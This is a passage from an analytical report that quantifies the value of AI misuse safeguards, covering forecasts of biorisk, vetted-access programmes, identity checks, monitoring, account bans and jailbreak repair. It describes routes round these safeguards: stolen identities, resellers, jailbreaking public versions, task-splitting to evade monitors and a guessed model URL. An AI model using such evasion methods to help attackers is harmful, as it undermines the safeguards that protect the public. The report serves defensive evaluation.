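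These errors don't cancel out. Overestimating how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory makes safeguards look more valuable than they are. Predicting that capabilities will arrive later than they do makes safeguards look less urgent, and a developer who trusted the predicted dates could have put off work it needed to do immediately.

The two surveys also cast doubt on forecasts based on test scores. In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI met that condition within months. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, their median estimate for 2028, before they saw the trial results, was only 0.3%. The panels and questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the later question was if anything broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The most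 likely explanation is that people are more alarmed by a hypothetical test score than by one that AI has already reached without visible consequences. SaferAI's models rely on the same kind of link between test scores and harm.

Laboratory results may be a better basis for such forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked what the yearly risk would be if the trial were repeated with newer models and more of the novices using AI succeeded. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of them succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of novice success therefore adds roughly 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk, or 20 expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. The July 2025 scenario, in which half of non-experts can synthesise influenza, implies about the same rate. Righetti's figures imply a rate about four times as high, though his scenario also includes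 help with planning.

A rate like this is more useful to a developer than an estimate for an all-or-nothing package, because the developer can use it to value partial protection. If a safeguard would cut novices' success from 25% to 15%, it would remove about 0.2 points of risk. The result still depends on how much AI raises novices' success. After seeing the trial's results, forecasters predicted that 11% of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2030. That is about 4 points above the trial's internet-only group, so AI would add about 0.1 points of yearly risk, a tenth of what it adds in the July 2025 scenario. Since experts' forecasts of AI test scores had been years too late, a developer might reasonably plan for more than 11%.

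Learning the results changed forecasters' estimates of the risk only modestly. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is defensible, even though the forecasters had overestimated the success rate with AI fivefold, because the trial tested beginners using 2025 models, while the forecast covers all human-caused outbreaks in 2028. Those include accidental leaks from laboratories, which a chatbot safeguard would do little to prevent, so even a perfect safeguard could remove only part of the 0.3%.

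### What a 200-fold disagreement does to the estimate

The 77 forecasters behind the median disagreed widely. A quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spans a factor of 200.

In the July 2025 study, AI multiplies the risk by about 4.2 and the safeguard package removes 89% of the increase. Even if the experts all accepted those proportions, they would still disagree about how much risk the package removes in absolute terms.

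| Starting risk per year | Points of risk removed | Expected deaths avoided per year | Highest cost the ALARP test could require, at £2 million per death and a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 0.014 | 14 | £280 million |
| 0.3% (median) | 0.85 | 850 | £17 billion |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 2.8 | 2,830 | £57 billion |

This table doesn't support a precise estimate of the benefit, but it can still settle some decisions. A package that cost £100 million a year would pass the test for at least three quarters of the forecasters. One that cost £5 billion would pass or fail depending on whose forecast the developer used.

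Using the median doesn't solve the problem, because expected harm depends on the average of the plausible risks, and a few high forecasts can dominate an average. If 4 of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 10%, they alone would add half a percentage point to the average, which is more than the median itself. Analysts should ignore these forecasts if they think the forecasters misread the question, but not if they think the forecasters might be right.

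Estimates can also depend on who is on the panel. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, compares superforecasters with specialists in biological risk. The superforecasters generally gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction, except for catastrophe from natural pathogens, where their median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%. In the July 2025 study, however, superforecasters and specialists gave similar answers.

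Proportions seem to be steadier than levels. Righetti reports a 90% range around each of his estimates, and his reviewers did the same.

| | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, current risk | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Righetti, with AI help | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Increase | 7.5-fold | about 7-fold | about 9-fold |
| Reviewers, current risk | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
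| Increase | 10-fold | 6-fold | about 3-fold |

Righetti's estimates of the current risk span a 70-fold range and the reviewers' span a 100-fold range, but the estimated increase with AI stays between 3-fold and 10-fold. This is partly because Righetti's model uses the same chance that a release becomes an epidemic with and without AI, so any error in it cancels out of the ratio. The comparison also matches the low end of one range with the low end of the other, which is not quite the same as asking each person for a ratio.

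The share of the added risk that a safeguard removes may be even steadier. The July 2025 panel also considered a milder scenario in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the package again brought the risk back close to its starting level. This share is enough to compare two safeguards against the same threat, but not to compare a biological classifier with a cyber one or to weigh either against its cost in pounds.

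The remaining risk is much less certain than the share removed. In the study, it is the difference between 0.4% and 0.3%, both medians of widely scattered answers. If each were off by 0.05 percentage points, the remaining risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.2 points, while the share removed would stay between 80% and 100%. Across that range, the package might look almost equally good to a developer deciding whether to adopt it, but very different to a regulator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

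More evidence seems to narrow the disagreement. When Parry and colleagues repeated their survey, the forecasts covered a much smaller range. But the participants had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts, so some of them may have moved towards the group without learning anything about epidemics. Murray's two groups each reached a shared view through discussion, but their views were incompatible. To tell learning from conformity, researchers could show some forecasters only the trial results and others only their colleagues' forecasts, then compare how far each group moves.

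## The protective value of access restrictions and identity checks

Access restrictions limit who can send requests, whereas classifiers and refusal training are meant to stop harmful requests from anyone. How much risk access restrictions remove depends on how many would-be attackers they keep out and what those people do instead.

### Forms of restriction

Developers restrict access in four main ways, which they often combine.

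| Restriction | What the developer does | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Keeps the model on servers it controls, so people can use it only as a service | Stealing the weights; using a similar open-weight model |
| Identity verification, or know-your-customer (KYC) | Checks who users are before giving them an account or a feature | Stolen or borrowed identities |
| Vetted access | Offers the public a guarded version and approved users one that refuses less | Posing as a professional; jailbreaking the public version |
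| Partner release | Gives the model only to a few chosen organisations | Leaks through a partner's or supplier's staff |

The other three depend on closed weights, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Licence terms offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use the licence explicitly prohibited.

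Some developers block countries under sanctions. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that users can avoid these blocks by hiding their location with a VPN, and that sanctions lists don't match the actual threats very well. In July 2025 the Forum still classed identity verification as an experimental or proposed technique. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to control access to their most dangerous features.

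### What OpenAI and Anthropic restrict

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber features at first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and some companies that OpenAI declined to name.

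OpenAI runs its vetted access through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, if they have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The higher tier, Red, is for organisations and requires separate approval and stronger checks. In November, OpenAI still offered the less restricted Astra only to Red customers. Neither tier allows customers to resell access or pass it on.

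OpenAI tested how much the tiers matter for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for a version of it trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cyber requests that each completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

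On these requests, an impostor would gain almost nothing from access to Blue and nearly everything from access to Red. But the test measured how often the models comply, not how well they resist jailbreaks. Because Blue turns off the filters around the model, an impostor using it would only have to get past the model's refusal training.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a scheme called Project Glasswing, and it later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. It now sells one underlying model as two products, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit help in risky areas. Only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

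Because Mythos and Fable share a model, an attacker who is denied access to Mythos can try to jailbreak Fable, so restricting Mythos protects only as well as Fable's safeguards do. The same is true of Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some attacks on the public version still worked.

The benefit of vetted access also depends on the alternative. It removes a lot of risk compared with giving everyone the less restricted version, but adds some compared with giving it to nobody, because a few attackers will get approved or use someone else's access. A developer that already blocks these requests for everyone and then opens a vetted programme is loosening a safeguard, so it can't count the programme as a reduction in misuse risk. The programme may well be worthwhile anyway, since OpenAI's *Trusted Access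 for Cyber* describes the aim as reducing friction for defenders. The calculations below compare restricted access with access for everyone.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a capability that the developer has restricted. Two get in with stolen identities, one by lying about a job, and two through a legitimate customer. The restriction keeps out the other 95. If half of those find an equally capable model elsewhere, it has really stopped 47.5 people:

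share stopped = share kept out × (1 − share of those displaced) = 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

| Attackers kept out | Share of them displaced | Attackers stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 95 | 50% | 47.5 |
| 99 | 50% | 49.5 |
| 95 | 20% | 76 |
| 95 | 90% | 9.5 |

Tightening the checks so that they keep out 99 of 100 attackers instead of 95 cuts the number who get in by four fifths, but it stops only two more attackers if the other two it keeps out turn to an alternative. This displacement has a much larger effect than the strictness of the checks, and the developer mostly can't control it. Stricter checks will rarely justify the extra trouble for honest customers if attackers have good alternatives, but even a check that some attackers get past can be worth having if they don't.

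The calculation treats all 100 people as equally dangerous, which probably overstates the restriction's benefit. Someone who can obtain a stolen identity or recruit an insider is likely to be better organised than the rest. If the five who get in would have caused 30% of the harm, the restriction affects only the other 70%, and displacement halves the reduction in harm to 35%.

The example also treats displacement as all or nothing, although most alternatives are somewhat worse than the restricted model. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of success without AI, 1% with the restricted model and 0.6% with the best alternative. If all 95 people switch to the alternative, the average chance across the 100 is

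0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.6% = 0.62%.

The restriction has removed 0.38 of the 0.8 points of uplift, or 47.5%. The result would be the same if half of the 95 blocked attackers had found an equally capable model and the other half had found nothing. Analysts therefore don't have to know which alternative each blocked attacker finds if they can estimate how much of the uplift these attackers recover on average.

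### How attackers get in

The Frontier Model Forum lists stolen identities as a weakness of identity checks but doesn't estimate how often they get through. DNA synthesis companies have a similar problem, since criminals can pass their customer checks with stolen credentials or shell companies. The Forum noted in 2025 that the law did not require these companies to screen customers and orders, and that not all of them did. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes screening as uneven across the industry. Displacement therefore matters here too, because a customer refused by a careful supplier may be able to order from a careless one.

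These sources explain how checks fail but don't give the 95% in the example. A developer could estimate it by sending itself test applications, some of them using real documents lent by volunteers to imitate identity theft. If none of 60 such applications succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5% on the true success rate. The developer would still learn little about applicants with genuine credentials and bad intentions. The Forum makes a similar point about laboratory staff, whose vetting may not predict what they will do later.

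Test applications also can't measure deterrence. The Forum suggests that linking use to a verified identity may discourage attempts at misuse. Even an easily fooled check could deter an impulsive offender who doesn't want to leave a name. A developer might compare the rate of dangerous requests before and after it introduces the check, but a fall could mean either that attackers gave up or that they went elsewhere.

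Attackers can also gain access without applying. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The group had learned about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak. Bloomberg said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no sign that the breach affected its core systems. Stricter vetting of partners would not have prevented this, because the group gained access through a supplier.

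The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% for 10 organisations and 78% for 150. Such a leak is less serious than a leak of the weights, since the developer can cut off the outsider's access once it notices. But an outsider who goes unnoticed may use the less restricted model for months.

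### The cost of a replacement account

Identity checks still help after an attacker has gained access. If a developer bans an attacker who keeps triggering its safeguards, identity checks make a new account harder to get. Clymer and colleagues give the example of login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, where a banned user would have difficulty registering again and would probably attract suspicion by trying.

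The developer has a separate team measure how much time an attacker loses to each ban. In the main test, nobody loses an account, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic. The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a fixed amount of time to their score for each ban, based on the separate team's results. This gives them a reason to avoid bans.

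In the earlier example, an attack takes 10 weeks and 50 requests, 30% of attackers give up after 12 weeks, and only 20% last longer. If the developer bans each account after five requests, the attacker needs ten accounts. This version of the example excludes the time spent on jailbreaks.

| Time to get one account | Time for ten accounts | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | under 2 hours | 0% |
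| 6 hours | 1.5 weeks | 0% |
| 10 hours | 2.5 weeks | 60% |

If the identity check takes an attacker 10 hours per account, the attack takes 12.5 forty-hour weeks, so attackers who give up at 12 weeks never finish. If the developer never banned anyone, the attacker would need only one account, and the same check would take 10 hours in total and remove no risk.

The experts' adjustment for illegal methods could be very large. If a verified account sold for $300 on a black market, the novice in the safety case could afford ten for $3,000 and avoid almost the whole delay. The price and availability of accounts would then matter more than the hours the separate team needed.

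The proposal also requires only one such test for each set of identity checks, which seems optimistic because stolen accounts may get cheaper or forgeries may get better while the checks stay the same. The developer would therefore have to repeat at least the expert adjustment from time to time.

### Displacement and the open-weight lag

The share of attackers who find elsewhere a model as capable as the restricted one is hard to observe, but analysts can roughly estimate it from how long it takes for such a model to become publicly downloadable.

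Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated this lag several times. Its 2024 estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A later estimate, cited by Zhang, was six months to a year, and in May 2026 Epoch put the lag at about four months. In July 2026, AISI put two open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These estimates come from different tests, so the lag may have shrunk less than they suggest, but both 2026 estimates are well under a year.

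Suppose blocked attackers have no good alternative until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and then all switch to it at once. A restriction that keeps out 95 of 100 attackers would have the following average effect.

| Lag | Attackers stopped per 100, first year | Attackers stopped per 100, first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | 16 |
| 6 months | 47.5 | 24 |
| 7 months | 55 | 28 |
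| 12 months | 95 | 47.5 |

Assuming that half of blocked attackers are displaced is equivalent to assuming a six-month lag and measuring over one year. With the four-month lag, the restriction stops about a third of attackers in the first year and none afterwards. A developer that assumed the early benefit lasted for a five-year product life would overstate the total 15-fold.

Displacement could start sooner than the lag suggests, because a rival's closed model, perhaps with weaker safeguards, may match the restricted one before any open model does. The lag also varies by subject. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran in August 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a biology test of troubleshooting and practical know-how, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other companies' open models did about as well. Keeping the closed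 model's weights private probably did little then to limit access to the kind of knowledge the test measured.

An alternative to a restricted model may come from the same developer. Anthropic publishes results for CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether models can find known software flaws again. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which is outside the restricted Mythos class, scored 81.3% without its safeguards. Anthropic's vetting programme now covers advanced cyber features on Opus 5.5. A restriction has to apply to each new model with the capability, or attackers can get that capability from the developer's next release.

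Displacement to open-weight models could also be slower than their lag behind closed models suggests. A new open-weight model might match an old closed one on a benchmark but be less reliable over weeks of real work. Large models need expensive hardware, and some novices may not know which model to choose or how to run it. These obstacles matter less if a company hosts the open model as an ordinary chatbot.

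Access restrictions protect against each capability only temporarily, but a developer can renew the protection by restricting each new generation of models. Attackers then stay a few months behind the frontier. If the risk from freely available frontier models doubled every year, a permanent four-month lag would keep the risk about 21% lower than with no lag, and a seven-month lag about 33% lower. These figures assume that nobody gets past the restrictions. If capabilities stopped improving, open models would catch up and the benefit would disappear.

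### What a delay is worth to defenders

The benefit of a delay also depends on whether defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find a fixed stock of flaws in existing software, and that attackers do harm in proportion to the flaws that remain. If only defenders have the model at first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers arrive. If they fix the rest at the same rate whether or not there was a delay, the share of harm that a perfect restriction prevents is simply the share of flaws they fix during it:

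share of harm prevented = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᴸ,

where *m* is the share of remaining flaws fixed each month and L is the delay in months.

| Flaws fixed per month during the delay | 4-month delay | 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 48% | 68% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The attacks in the bottom row happen later, but there are just as many of them. This formula counts harm over the whole life of the flaws, while the earlier table averages over one or two years.

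There is some evidence that defenders use the time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says every member was using Mythos Preview at large scale within the first weeks. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control over a computer. It also reported a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine to Google, which fixed it. A fix to software that millions of people use can protect far more people than those in the few organisations with access to the model.

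After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix and users have to install it, and a published fix can help attackers locate the flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once attackers have such a model, anyone slow to install updates is exposed almost immediately. The fixing rate in the formula should therefore count installed fixes, although they are harder to count than discovered flaws.

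A tight restriction can also slow the defence it is meant to help. Anthropic wants its partners' methods to spread to the millions of organisations and developers who are vulnerable to cyberattacks, most of which have no access to Mythos. If a wider programme raised the monthly fixing rate from 5% to 15%, a four-month delay would prevent 48% of the harm instead of 19%. The wider programme would then prevent as much harm as a perfect restriction at the 5% rate even if it mistakenly admitted 60% of attackers, provided that those attackers didn't share their access.

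Delay is probably worth less against biological attacks, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to disease the way they patch software. The nearest equivalent is to improve the checks on DNA orders or prepare vaccines and treatments. CSIS warns that DNA companies would probably miss new designs because they screen against lists of known agents, which have only about 150 distinct entries even for international orders. Replacing those lists across the industry would take much longer than four months, so most of the benefit would come from preventing attacks during the delay.

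## The protective value of monitoring, account bans and fast repair

Classifiers and identity checks act before a model helps anyone, while monitoring, account bans, reports to the police and repairs act only after it has answered. These later measures can't take back an answer that an attacker already has, so their benefit depends on how much more help the attacker needs and how quickly the developer reacts.

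### The time a ban costs

Suppose an attacker needs 60 days of use to finish a project. The developer takes 20 days on average to notice and ban an account, and a replacement costs the attacker 3 days. Then

time lost = days of use needed ÷ average life of an account × days to replace one = 60 ÷ 20 × 3 = 9 days.

The project takes about 69 days instead of 60. This 9-day delay removes about 9% of the risk if attackers' average patience is 92 days, as in the earlier table, and nearly half if their average patience is 14 days.

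These inputs are invented, but two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are close to them. Criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service used it against other targets for about three weeks. A reseller that gave virologists covert access to Claude returned within days of a ban in May 2026 and was using new identities within weeks.

Resellers can also shorten the delay caused by bans, because they replace accounts for the attacker. If the average account lasted only 5 days, the attacker would lose 36 days at 3 days per replacement, but only half a day if a reseller could supply each new account within an hour. Attackers can also keep spares. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who planned backup accounts for their work on Facebook, and an attacker could do the same with a chatbot.

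### Interruption and deterrence

The calculation treats a ban only as lost time. It leaves out attackers whom the police stop and people who never try because they expect the developer to be watching.

Police action and deterrence could each matter more than the delay. Suppose each ban has a 10% chance of leading to police action that ends the project. Over three bans, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Suppose also that fear of monitoring deters a fifth of would-be attackers. Of 100 attackers, 80 would start, about 58 would escape the police and about 53 would also outlast the 9-day delay. Monitoring and bans would then remove 47% of the risk, compared with 9% from the delay alone.

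Monitoring is a weaker deterrent when attackers can switch to another model. An arrest remains just as protective, since it also stops attackers who could have managed without the monitored model.

Police can act only if several earlier steps succeed. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before contacting the police. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer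 the first account to the police.

In a test of the detector alone, this case would have counted as a success. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attackers, reviewers confirm 90% of those, the developer refers 30% of the confirmed cases, and the police stop half of the people referred to them. These steps together stop only 12% of attackers. A perfect detector would raise this to 13.5%, whereas referring 60% of confirmed cases would double it to 24%. But referring more people also means referring more innocent people.

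### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Catastrophic misuse is so rare that even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will probably find all ten but also flag about 100,000 innocent users, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 is an attacker.

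Human reviewers can work through such a list. At ten minutes per case, 100,000 cases take about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight to nine people. But if the reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent cases, the confirmed cases will include 1,000 innocent people and nine or ten attackers, so a confirmed case is still a poor basis for calling the police.

Waiting for a second flag helps much more, if the detector does not keep flagging the same innocent users. If its mistakes were unrelated, only 100 innocent users would trigger it twice. But a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger it every week. The table assumes that 2% of the wrongly flagged users do such work, and that reviewers confirm 90% of real attackers.

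| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 100 million |
| After one flag | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| After a second flag | 9.8 | about 2,100 |
| After human review | 8.8 | about 21 |

That leaves about 30 people, few enough to investigate properly. An attacker who needs only a few days of help may finish before the second flag, a drawback of the filtering that the table omits.

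Two different kinds of signal are better evidence of misuse than the same signal twice, because an innocent user is less likely to trigger both. In the reseller case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application also pointed to a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate the reseller and uncover a platform serving dozens of researchers. The classifier had already blocked the request, so the investigation's benefit was finding the other users.

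Repeated signals can also reveal a plan that is not apparent from any single request. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected them only because the activity was sustained.

Published error rates are usually per prompt, so an analyst who needs a rate per user has to convert them. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and a typical user sends 100 a month, it will flag about 9.5% of innocent users every month, assuming that its errors are independent. With 100 million innocent users, that is 9.5 million people, whereas applying the per-prompt rate directly to users would give 100,000.

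Independent tests suggest that 0.1% is optimistic even for single prompts. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised detectors with general-purpose language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 did best overall. It caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised by a jailbreak, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised tool, caught about 80% of the jailbreak prompts but almost none of the plain harmful questions. (The paper's summary table seems to have these two column headings swapped, since its breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard missing nearly every plain question.)

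The test also suggests that a monitor can add protection even when it is no smarter than the model it watches. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classified as harmful in a separate check, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A monitor could flag those exchanges.

Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single prompts, not long conversations or account histories, and had no access to the monitors that large developers run in-house. Their set of plain prompts is also too small to verify very low error rates. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but the set has only 990 plain prompts, including the harmful ones.

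### How fast a repair has to be

Repair limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and retrains its model and classifiers on them every 24 hours.

The table shows the earlier example at different repair speeds. In that example, an attack takes 10 weeks and 50 requests, a universal jailbreak takes 7 hours to find, and a delay of more than two weeks removes 60% of the risk.

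| When the developer repairs a jailbreak | Jailbreaks the attacker needs | Time lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 7 hours | 0% |
| After 5 requests | 10 | 70 hours (under 2 weeks) | 0% |
| After 3 requests | 17 | 119 hours (about 3 weeks) | 60% |
| After every request | 50 | 350 hours (nearly 9 weeks) | 60% |

The table assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak. One that its classifiers miss and its finder keeps private could last for months.

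Testing repair is awkward because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on all the test requests before the next daily update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real attacker would have little use for more than three answers a day, so the developer in their example updates the safeguards after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, there may be too few repairs to judge. The developer can then make several variants of each jailbreak, give them to different red-teamers and see how long each one keeps working.

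Sometimes the developer can't repair a weakness within a day. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the model suddenly behaves as if it had no safeguards. Simulated attackers start at random times, and those partway through an attack keep their progress. The risk rises gradually because an attack takes time even with the model's full help. In the run they illustrate, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer that needs one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access would act in time.

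Both figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response arbitrary. The time available to respond depends partly on how close the risk was to the threshold before the failure. Suppose the threshold is a 0.3% yearly chance of a successful attack, and that without safeguards the risk would climb steadily to 0.5% over six months. If the risk starts at 0.1%, it crosses the threshold after three months. If it starts at 0.25%, it crosses after about five weeks, which leaves almost no room for delay if the response takes a month.

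The one-month repair period also starts only when the developer learns of the problem. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks first, the repair comes too late in the illustrated run as well. The simulation, like the uplift model, holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out anyone who makes an attempt because they heard about the jailbreak.

Even daily repairs are too slow for some threats. Anthropic describes intruders who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, the same intruders went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. To stop attacks like these, a developer has to block the requests automatically, because a ban or repair can protect only later victims.

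Slow projects can also escape the effects of bans and fast repair if the attacker gathers the help early. An attacker who could use all 50 answers at once would need only one jailbreak and would lose 7 hours, however quickly the developer repaired it. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

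### What developers have caught

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they detect. Among the best documented cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it identified them.

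The case shows that monitoring can catch a capable attacker, though only after some intrusions had succeeded. It doesn't show how much harm the bans prevented. That depends on how many more organisations the group would have broken into using Claude, minus any it later broke into with other tools, and Anthropic can't see that second number.

Other reports give reasons to expect a good deal of displacement. The banned reseller's platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation of probable Russian origin that had returned after an earlier disruption.

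Monitoring also can't review records that the developer doesn't keep. After the May ban, the reseller's customers kept accessing Claude through business partners whose contracts exclude data retention. If a fifth of attackers used such channels, a monitor that caught 90% of the rest would catch only 72% of all attackers.

Ban counts are much larger than the number of cases in these reports, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, for every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

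The reversals give a rough idea of how many bans were wrongful. Anthropic reversed 0.4% of all bans, which probably understates the share that were wrongful because many innocent people won't bother to appeal. It reversed 11% of the bans that were appealed, which probably overstates the share because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If the true share lies between the two, Anthropic wrongly banned between 42,000 and 1.2 million accounts in six months.

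### Measuring the share missed

A developer can't tell from the number of users it caught how many it missed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail to study. A monitor that catches 832 attackers could be catching 83% of 1,000 or 1% of 83,200. The same problem applies to the more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted by October 2025. A higher count the next year could result from more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

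Systematic searches are more informative than selected cases because they cover a defined group and period. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search still missed anyone investigators couldn't link to one of these institutions.

Developers could measure the missed share directly by planting test cases. Testers would open accounts, act out misuse projects over several weeks at a realistic pace, and use resellers or split their work across accounts as real offenders do. The reviewers would not know which accounts were tests. If they caught 48 of 60, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%. The developer would also learn how long each account lasted, which could replace the invented figure in the 20-day example.

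Such a test should follow each case through detection, review, the ban and the decision whether to refer it to the police, but stop before an actual report is made. It would probably overstate performance against the most capable attackers, because testers can only use tricks they know about. It also couldn't measure deterrence. The threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe cases but give no detection rate of this kind. Bengio and colleagues attribute the general lack of evidence on how well safeguards work in practice partly to the pace of AI development, which makes realistic testing difficult.

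Outside tips offer an easier way to check a developer's detection rate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse. Suppose outsiders alert a developer to 20 operations, and its own systems had already flagged 12. The developer's detection rate would be about 60% if the tips were a fair sample of all misuse. The true rate is probably lower, because operations careless enough for outsiders to notice are also easier for the developer to detect.

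## Dividing a joint risk reduction among several safeguards

A developer can learn what share of attackers its monitoring catches by planting test accounts. If it also runs a classifier, that share overstates what monitoring adds, because the classifier would have stopped many of the same people. Developers increasingly combine safeguards applied during training, when users send requests and afterwards, a strategy that Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth. An analyst may know how much risk these safeguards remove together but not how much to credit to each. For the biorisk package, for example, experts forecast only a joint effect.

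### Two safeguards and three answers

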